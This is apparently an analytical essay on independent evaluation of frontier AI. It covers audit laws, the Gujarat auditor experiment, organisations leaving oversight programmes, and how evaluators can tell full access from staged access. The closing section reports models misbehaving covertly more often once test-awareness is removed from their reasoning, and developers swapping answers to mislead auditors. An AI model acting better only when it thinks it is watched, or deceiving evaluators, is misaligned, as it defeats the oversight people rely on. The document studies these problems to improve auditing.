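Neither the Illinois nor the EU rules on evaluators specify what happens if an evaluator resigns. An Illinois developer would have to hire a replacement to complete its annual audit, but the audit section does not require the developer or the departing auditor to tell the state why the auditor left. The departing auditor may be bound by confidentiality, and the replacement might never learn the reason. In the EU, the second exception covers a developer that fails to appoint an evaluator, but it is unclear whether that includes a developer whose evaluator quits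 halfway through. This gap is serious because an auditor who resigns over missing evidence has information the regulator would want.

### Licensed evaluators and the White House accord

Illinois lets a developer hire any auditor that meets the state's tests of competence and independence. In June 2025, Fathom, the nonprofit run by Andrew Freedman, proposed a stricter system in which the government would license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

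California adopted part of this idea in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives in July. The Act, which Fathom helped to draft, would make verification organisations part of federal law.

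Licensing restricts who can be an evaluator, but it does not by itself determine who chooses among the licensed evaluators or who pays them. If developers choose and pay, a lenient organisation could still win the most business, though it would risk losing its licence. Licensing could also help with resignations, because an evaluator who left would have an obvious official to tell, provided that the law let it speak.

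The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed voluntarily, and it has none of these mechanisms. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and called the agreement "morally binding". CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled how evaluators should be funded, how much access they would get or how they would report. A company could apparently keep its promise by giving an evaluator of its choice a few days with one model. A developer in Illinois also chooses its auditor, but it must hand over the relevant documents and publish the result, and the state can take it to court.

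### Whether voluntary programmes delay laws

The accord is the best evidence for those who think voluntary evaluation hinders legislation. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them keep policing themselves. CNBC reports that critics compare letting AI companies write the rules to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

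Britain may be another example. MPs noticed in 2024 that AISI could not get some models, and more than two years later it still had no power to demand them. As long as most developers cooperated, ministers had little reason to confront them over a law. They may also have had other reasons, such as not wanting to antagonise the US government.

However, the EU, Illinois and California passed laws despite years of voluntary testing, and some developers supported the laws. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's provision on verification organisations, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level. Company support does not prove that a law is strong. Lawmakers amended the Illinois bill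 partly to meet concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and they delayed its start from 2027 to 2028.

The opposite argument is that these laws depend on qualified evaluators, and few exist yet. Illinois calls for auditors with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. The EU excuses developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage weakens the rule. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, though it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Freedman, who wants legislation, still called voluntary work with developers "a muscle worth developing in the interim".

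That work can produce methods that future auditors could use on any developer's records, such as the random check that exposed the missing transcripts at OpenAI. AISI has also contributed Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could also help to set requirements for private evaluators, and that Britain's national accreditation body could then certify evaluators against those requirements.

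The case for building methods seems stronger where a law has already passed, because the law will need them. It is weaker at the US federal level, where the government has offered voluntary evaluation instead of regulation.

Voluntary work can also lower the standard that a law later enforces. The EU Code defines "best practice" partly as what developers of the riskiest models accept among themselves. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. If evaluators routinely accept short tests, approved lists of interviewees and vetoes over publication, a developer could argue that these are normal practice. Evaluators can weaken that argument by saying publicly which of their terms were inadequate.

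## Experiments on who pays and chooses the auditor

Under both the EU's Code and the Illinois law, a developer chooses its own outside evaluator. Evidence on how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty comes from other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors for more than a decade.

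### Gujarat's ordinary audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

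The system had safeguards that would seem respectable in an AI programme. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

But a plant could still look for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

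### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test new rules in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions, which put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
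3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of ordinary plants. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

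| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | About 5% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean. At ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

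Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at an ordinary one. The reform therefore got more honest reports from firms that were still filing misleading ones elsewhere, so its effect did not come only from attracting honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at ordinary plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty ordinary plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

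Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the board's penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board responded with a closure warning or a utility cut-off more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so they had little to fear from an honest report.

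### Which change did the work

Because the researchers chose at random which plants came under the new rules, the experiment is strong evidence that the rules as a package made auditors more honest and reduced pollution. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes together. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

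The researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. Anyone who copies only the central fund therefore can't expect the same results as in Gujarat.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Auditors at plants under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the first three changes probably had some effect together. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. That suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed.

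Two years is also a short time. The researchers warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Factory audits in 66 countries

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. It used one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage.

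When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 compared with 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

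Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, and adjusted for the number of audits it had already had, since factories tend to fix problems over time. But they did not assign payers or auditors at random, and nobody independently counted the violations. A factory may have had fewer violations when it paid. The researchers found no sign of this in their interviews, because brands nearly always decided who paid and did not seem to base the decision on a factory's record.

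The 8% difference is small compared with the one in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that the factories seldom chose the auditor, even when they paid. If so, stopping companies from choosing their auditors may matter more than stopping them from paying. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the factory research published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, instead treats the findings as support for ending payment by the audited organisation and for rotating auditors.

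### Repeating an AI evaluation

The repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus in Gujarat depended on a limit with an agreed unit, 150 milligrams of airborne particles per cubic metre, and on a second team being able to measure the same chimney ten days later. A model's alignment has no agreed unit. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer, a third opinion does not settle who is right. Paying evaluators to agree with one another would encourage them to guess the conventional view and would penalise an evaluator who correctly saw a danger that others had missed.

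Tests of what a model can do are closer to pollution readings, because a second team could run the same tasks on the same version of the model and catch careless or invented scores. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating, so a second team could reproduce every run and still not know which estimate to believe.

Repeat checks would be most useful for the facts behind an evaluator's judgement. A second team could compare a developer's answers on an assurance checklist with its training records, or read the redacted passages and say whether the evaluator had described them fairly. Checking the auditor was enough in Gujarat because the auditors took their own readings, but AI evaluators often rely on what the developer tells them, so someone would need to check the developer's information too.

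The rate of false reports in Gujarat is weak evidence of how often AI evaluators mislead anyone. There is no sign that METR or Apollo invents results. An evaluator is more likely to soften a sentence or decide not to press a question, and repeating the tests would not reveal either.

Gujarat's low audit fees have a close parallel in AI, where even an honest evaluator can't do a thorough job without enough time and money. An auditor in Gujarat who was paid 24,000 rupees for 40,000 rupees' worth of work had to skip some of it, and auditors there made up the missing numbers. SecureBio also had to skip some work in its short test of GPT-6 Astra, but it said so publicly.

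### Dependence on money and dependence on access

METR already has much of the financial independence that Gujarat's central fund gave auditors. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. This independence is expensive because METR has to compete with AI developers for researchers, as elizabethbarnes pointed out in an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other evaluators, such as Faculty, whose work Anthropic will fund directly, are closer to Gujarat's old system.

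However, METR depends on developers for access. A donor could in principle pay for the computing that developers provide for free, but could not give METR access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

Plants in the Gujarat experiment had a strong reason to let an auditor in, because a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The experiment shows what can happen when the audited company loses control of the auditor's appointment and fee, but not how auditors behave when the company can keep them out altogether.

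The pressure to keep access may also be harder for an evaluator to resist than the pressure to keep a fee. An evaluator can hardly pretend that softening a report to keep a fee serves the public, but can sincerely believe that softening it to keep access does, because without access nobody outside the company would know anything. METR gave roughly this reason for its restraint after the Hugging Face investigation. It may have been right, but an evaluator can use the same reasoning to justify one small concession after another.

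Most conflict-of-interest rules cover money and careers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that staff observe a cooling-off period when moving between an auditor and a developer. These rules are sensible, particularly since many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. But an evaluator that follows all of them could still worry that the developer won't invite it back.

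In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called for formal commitments on access for outside evaluators. Such a commitment would make evaluators less dependent on the developer if the developer could not withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

### Taking the choice away from developers

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. An oversight board could also discipline auditors and require them to rotate. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of outside auditors whom the developer has not selected. Either proposal could prevent a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but only if the developer had to give access to whoever was chosen.

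Assigning AI evaluators at random would be difficult. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, all doing much the same job, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. By contrast, there are only a few dozen AI evaluators in the world, and they specialise. It would make no sense to pick SecureBio at random to look for scheming. A public body could instead choose a suitable evaluator for each job, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

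AI evaluators would probably also need longer assignments. Duflo and colleagues thought that more than a year might be better where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, as an evaluator would at a frontier AI company. But the factory study gives a reason not to keep the same evaluators at one company indefinitely.

Well-known evaluators might have stronger incentives to be accurate because they have reputations to protect. METR would lose far more from one discredited report than an obscure audit firm in Gujarat would. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few competitors have better incentives to be accurate, even when their clients hire them. But they argue from recent American history, including the failures of the credit rating agencies, that these incentives are unreliable without regulatory oversight.

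Honest evaluations may also change little if developers face no consequences for bad results. In Gujarat, only the plants at serious risk of closure or disconnection cut their pollution much. Illinois will be able to fine developers that break its law, but it lets them choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat did before the experiment. A developer that dislikes one year's report can therefore hire a different auditor the next year.

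## Organisations that withdrew from oversight programmes

Few AI evaluators have publicly withdrawn from a developer's safety programme. Apollo criticised its access at OpenAI in December 2026 but continued negotiating. Other fields have a handful of well-documented cases in which campaign groups, audit firms or research funders left programmes meant to make companies or governments more accountable. Financial auditors have formal rules about when to resign, but campaign groups and funders have to decide for themselves.

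Some of these organisations left because they could not get the evidence they needed to vouch for anything. Others had the evidence but could no longer influence how the programme used it.

### Global Witness and the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is a voluntary scheme, launched in 2003, under which governments certify that rough diamonds have not helped fund rebel wars. Global Witness, a British campaign group, exposed the trade in diamonds that funded such wars in 1998. It also helped set up the scheme and served as an official observer.

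Global Witness knew much about the scheme's failures. In Zimbabwe, the army had seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed about 200 miners. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who had left the scheme in 2009, described other failures in a commentary published alongside AFP's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). By 2006, smugglers were clearly taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country, but the other governments accepted Venezuela's false assurance that mining would stop. The scheme's own review teams repeatedly reported weak controls in African countries, and polite recommendations followed. Governments made decisions by consensus, so any one of them could block a reform.

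In June 2011 Global Witness and allied groups walked out of a meeting of the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, in Kinshasa after the chairman allowed two companies to sell Marange diamonds. Charmian Gooch, a founding director, warned in *Global Witness Founding Director's statement on NGO Coalition walk-out* (2011) that governments had "a very narrow window of opportunity" to prove that the scheme was not window dressing. The groups boycotted the next full meeting in November, where governments approved exports from Marange. Global Witness resigned on 5 December. It called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering" and wanted governments to replace voluntary promises with laws requiring independent audits.

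The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, replied that the scheme had approved only mines that followed the rules. Its president added that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", AFP reported.

The other campaign groups stayed engaged, so their record is a partial test of his argument. They wanted the scheme to cover violence by governments as well as by rebels, because the official definition of a conflict diamond excludes stones from a field where a national army has killed the miners. IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) reports that a three-year round of reform talks ended that year without meaningful change. In 2025 governments failed for the third year in a row to agree on a wider definition. The campaigners admitted in the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken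 Kimberley Process* (2025) that they sounded "like a broken record". On 30 November 2026 even the president of the World Diamond Council pleaded with delegates for "a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

The scheme's problems remained after Global Witness left, even though other groups stayed for fifteen years. Jaff Bamenjo, who coordinates the groups that stayed, said in IDEX Online's *Sunk* that African countries, Russia and their allies had refused to include state forces in one earlier attempt at reform. Campaign groups have little power over such refusals, whether or not they attend the meetings. By leaving, Global Witness at least stopped lending its name to certificates it did not trust. It also planned to keep working with the other groups, so it probably lost less by leaving than it would have if it had been working alone.

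### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a forum where technology companies, academics and campaign groups discuss good practice, so it is less concerned with inspection than the Kimberley Process is. Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped members would "create and enforce accountability mechanisms".

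Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. It complained that civil society's role was shrinking, and wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar tools of mass surveillance, which it did not expect the partnership to support, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). The disagreement was therefore partly about aims, and even a more effective partnership might not have satisfied Access Now.

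Global Witness had publicly warned governments and then given them five months to respond. Access Now resigned with a friendly letter and set no conditions for returning, so the companies had nothing specific to concede. The partnership carried on, and a month later it announced a public database of AI incidents, which it had presumably been preparing before Access Now left.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and secret orders

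Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008. Two years earlier, trust between companies and human rights groups had been at a low point. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. The initiative's members were supposed to produce an honest audit of how the companies protected privacy and free expression. Companies were to be frank in confidential discussions, and human rights groups could then endorse joint statements.

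In 2013, documents leaked from the US National Security Agency revealed how far the government had interfered with internet companies' security. The law barred the companies from discussing the secret orders they had received, so an assessor could ask a company the right questions and still get incomplete answers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member, resigned that October. EFF (2013) did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly created, so it could not sign statements that relied on what the companies told it. EFF had long worried that the initiative was too slow to take a stand, but it mentioned no earlier ultimatum in its letter. It would not feel comfortable taking part until there were serious reforms of American surveillance, which the member companies could ask for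 but not enact.

EFF was careful not to condemn the groups that stayed. It credited the initiative with making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. It planned to keep advising those companies under its own name and "with our own provisos".

Three weeks later, the initiative applauded six technology companies, four of them members, for urging the US Senate to reform surveillance and allow more openness (Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013)). EFF's resignation probably did not prompt the companies' appeal. EFF acknowledged in its letter that they already wanted permission to disclose more, and the leaks had put them under far more pressure than one resignation could. The initiative continued, and another member, a human rights centre at New York University, resigned in 2016.

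### Labour audits in Xinjiang

Brands hire audit firms to check that their suppliers do not use forced labour. In Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where Uyghurs and other Muslims face severe repression, auditors could not interview workers candidly. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (March 2020) described how companies used the audits anyway. Costco said it had relied on one when it ordered babies' pyjamas from a supplier that Zenz and Nova accused of abuses. The Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsibly grown cotton, used an audit by the French firm Bureau Veritas to justify continuing to work with another company. Zenz and Nova argued that such audits could prolong abuses.

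That September, five organisations said they would not carry out labour audits in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, RINA, Sumerra and Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (Human Rights Watch, 2020). RINA and Sumerra had apparently never worked on such audits there, but the other three had. The Trusted Professional, an accountancy publication, reported that auditors said the heavy police presence made independent inspection nearly impossible, and that the Chinese government had detained some who tried.

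The following month the Better Cotton Initiative announced that it would cease all activities in Xinjiang. This departure may be the most likely to have influenced others, because it removed the document that brands had used to justify buying from the region. In a separate article, Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that auditors who publicly admit what they cannot check put brands on notice.

Others shared the audit firms' view. At about the same time, the US House of Representatives voted 406 to 3 for a bill to block imports from Xinjiang unless there was compelling evidence that they were free of forced labour. WITA's *What Forced Labor in Xinjiang Means for Supply Chain Due Diligence* notes that the bill, like American officials before it, described audits there as unreliable. H&M had cut ties with an indirect supplier only days before the five organisations spoke. The five may have been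 responding partly to opinion that had already shifted.

Audits in Xinjiang did not end either. In June 2023 Volkswagen announced one at a plant belonging to its Chinese joint venture, and in December it reported no indications of forced labour. MSCI, a ratings company, then removed a red flag from Volkswagen's stock. Senior staff at the consultancy that arranged the audit had concerns about it, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Coalition Calls on Industry to Cease Audits in Uyghur Region*. This is one case from three years later, but it illustrates what opponents of withdrawal fear. A company found someone to do work that well-known auditors had declared impossible, and investors accepted the result.

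### A deadline for Facebook

In 2018, Social Science One, which the professors Gary King and Nate Persily created, offered academics Facebook data for studying the company's effect on elections. The Social Science Research Council would run an independent review to choose the projects. Foundations paid for the research, so the scholars did not depend on Facebook for money.

The 83 chosen scholars depended on Facebook for data, but by August 2019 they had only part of what they had been told to expect, mainly because Facebook had not delivered its full dataset of shared links. This made some of the research impossible. Facebook cited privacy, security and the need to comply with European data protection law, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data*.

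The eight foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the data and recommended winding the project down if it did not. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) set out the terms. The council stopped reviewing new proposals at once but promised existing researchers their full grants, whether or not the data arrived. If Facebook delivered, the foundations might extend their support. This was the most carefully planned of the withdrawals, because Facebook knew exactly what it had to hand over and by when, and existing researchers' funding was protected.

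The project still did not get the full data by the deadline. The Hewlett Foundation announced that the foundations would not extend their support and that the original project would wind down by the end of 2019. Facebook and Social Science One said they would continue and expand the work without the foundations. A large dataset of links came out in 2020, with King and Persily among its authors. The deadline may have sped up its release, though Facebook had already been working on it.

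Facebook later admitted a serious mistake in data it had shared with at least 110 researchers. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* recounts that the company had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political affiliation, who made up almost half its US users. This omission was much harder for anyone outside Facebook to detect than the problem the foundations faced in 2019, when a promised dataset had not arrived.

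### Wagner's "independence by permission"

Facebook's next big research partnership, a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, drew on many of the same academics. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who recruited fellow members of Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the study. The outside academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the research design and the interpretation of results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.

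Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and read emails, drafts and governing documents. In July 2023, when the first four papers appeared, he published his assessment, "Independence by permission", in *Science*. He wrote that the research was trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future work with industry.

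Because Wagner had stayed, his criticism was specific. He explained in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics never had the raw data on their own computers. Meta also would not let them create new platform features and test whether these reduced polarisation. One team asked for network data, showing who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or there had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

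He also noticed that Meta influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told him they expected these to show the smallest effects. There were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political problems.

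Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, claimed that the papers added to evidence that the company's platforms alone did little to cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought some of his claims went beyond the results. Meta publicised the research in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), which described the academics as fully independent, mentioned that Wagner had observed the whole process, and quoted his summary of the findings.

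### The dispute over the election findings

A more serious challenge came from outside the project. In one of the project's first papers, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm arranges, with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one.

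Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during Guess and colleagues' experiment. Meta designed the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. For much of the study, Guess and colleagues had been testing an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

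Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after the election. If that fall applied to the whole experiment and the two measures were comparable, the 40.9% difference would have been only about 22% without the changes. Neither assumption fully holds, because the changes affected only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Election misinformation may also have been more common than usual in those months, in which case the effect of the changes was larger than the 24% fall.

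The original authors replied that they had compared the new feed with whatever algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had acknowledged in the paper that a different algorithm might have changed the results. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to other periods but stood by their overall conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The editors of *Science* still published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent.

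Meta said that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced them publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Few people outside Meta could have known how little the researchers had discussed them, but Wagner's 500 hours of meetings had apparently not alerted him to the problem. Bagchi and colleagues, who were outsiders, raised it using the dataset of links that came out of Social Science One after its funders had left. If King and Persily had left too, Bagchi and colleagues might have had much less to check the study against.

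Wagner's criticism has not led to an obviously better arrangement. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, introducing an article that Tucker co-wrote, says collaboration of this kind "rarely happens" (*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) still treats the 2020 project as the most notable example.

### Whether leaving made a difference

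| Who left | Main reason | What happened to the programme | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness, 2011 | No influence | Continued with largely the same definition | Any government could block reform, whoever attended |
| EFF, 2013 | No evidence | Continued and backed surveillance reform | The leaks had already put companies under pressure |
| Social Science One's funders, 2019 | No evidence | Lost its funding, but continued and released data | Facebook was already preparing the data |
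| Audit firms in Xinjiang, 2020 | No evidence | A cotton certifier also left; at least one company later found another auditor | Politicians and campaigners were also attacking the audits |
| Access Now, 2020 | No influence | Continued | The partnership was unlikely to back the bans it wanted |

None of these departures closed a whole programme. Programmes clearly lost something practical in only two cases, when the foundations withdrew their money and when the audit firms stopped producing reports that brands relied on. Global Witness, EFF and Access Now had mainly contributed expertise and credibility, and the programmes continued without them. METR and Apollo also supply test results, but a developer can run its own tests or look for another evaluator, so their departure might do it little harm beyond embarrassment.

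An organisation that withdraws because it cannot get evidence can achieve something even if nobody reacts. For example, an auditor that stops certifying factories it cannot inspect also stops misleading the people who read its certificates. When an organisation leaves for lack of influence, what it achieves depends much more on how others respond. Global Witness could have kept publishing accurate reports about Zimbabwe from inside the Kimberley Process. Its best reason to leave was that its presence made the scheme look more trustworthy than it was.

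The obstacles to getting evidence were also unusual. They were American secrecy law, European privacy law and the Chinese police, and a resignation has little effect on any of them. Facebook probably had some room to do more within the law. OpenAI has much more room, since it could decide on its own to widen Apollo's access. A threat to leave might therefore be more effective there. Such a threat would have been useless to AISI in September 2026, when the White House wanted developers to withhold their models.

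These five departures are weak evidence about the effects of withdrawal. They are known only because someone published a letter or spoke to a newspaper, and an organisation that quietly declines to renew an agreement leaves little trace. Organisations also tend to leave when a programme is already in trouble, so whatever happened next might have happened anyway. The Kimberley Process comes closest to a comparison because some campaigners left and others stayed. But they were all trying to change the same scheme, and nobody knows whether those who stayed would have achieved more if Global Witness had stayed too.

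## How to tell full access from staged access

The foundations behind Social Science One could tell that Facebook had not provided everything it promised, because a dataset was missing. An AI evaluator may find it much harder to notice incomplete access, because a developer can provide desks, laptops and thousands of documents and still leave out the few that matter.

Access is staged if the developer arranges for evaluators to see a selected or prepared picture. Phased access, such as Anthropic's three tiers, is different because it widens over time. Access is ceremonial if it lets the developer say that outsiders evaluated its models but is too limited to change any conclusion. Ceremonial access doesn't require deceit, since a developer can openly give an evaluator too little time. With either staged or ceremonial access, the evaluator will probably report finding nothing wrong.

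### What a clean report is worth

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 evaluations, 300 of them on a system with a serious fault, and there are no false alarms.

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults that evaluators find | 20% | 80% |
| Faults found | 60 | 240 |
| Faults missed | 240 | 60 |
| Clean reports | 940 | 760 |
| Clean reports that are wrong | 240 (26%) | 60 (8%) |

Before reading any report, an outsider would put the chance of a serious fault at 30%. A clean report lowers that to 8% if the evaluator had broad access, but only to 26% if access was narrow, even if the evaluator was honest and competent. The two reports could be identical, so a reader can't tell how reassuring either one is without knowing what the evaluator could have found. A second clean report adds very little if its evaluator had the same blind spots.

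Reports of a fault don't have this problem, because with no false alarms a fault is equally real whichever team found it.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages. Most of the tests below are rough ways to judge whether an evaluator's access was closer to 20% or 80%.

### What outputs alone can show

Many outside evaluators see only what a model writes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended such access as the minimum, partly because an auditor can use the same test however a developer builds its model. It also claimed that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if both the model and the developer treat the evaluator like any other user.

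Models can behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing nonprofit AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to remove its speculation about being in a test. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who could only send questions would have seen the lower figure. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss this awareness. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote.

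Developers could also treat evaluators differently. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. They trained detectors to spot the swap and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of questions asked. Detectors with access to all the model's internal layers averaged roughly 0.7.

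The same researchers tried to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors built with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors built with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But even with the most data and full access, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the training data. An evaluator with complete white-box access could therefore still miss a new form of deception.

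Goyal and colleagues found that more access helped little in measuring whether a model treated two groups of people equally. Asking the model more questions helped much more, because equal treatment was a matter of average outputs. Their swapping and fairness experiments used small, purpose-built models, and better detectors might do better with the same access. Still, the results are a good reason to ask whether the access suited the question, and not just whether it was deep.

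### Comparing the promise with what arrived

The easiest test is to compare each item the developer announced with what the evaluator received and when. Apollo based its complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its scope on a comparison like this.

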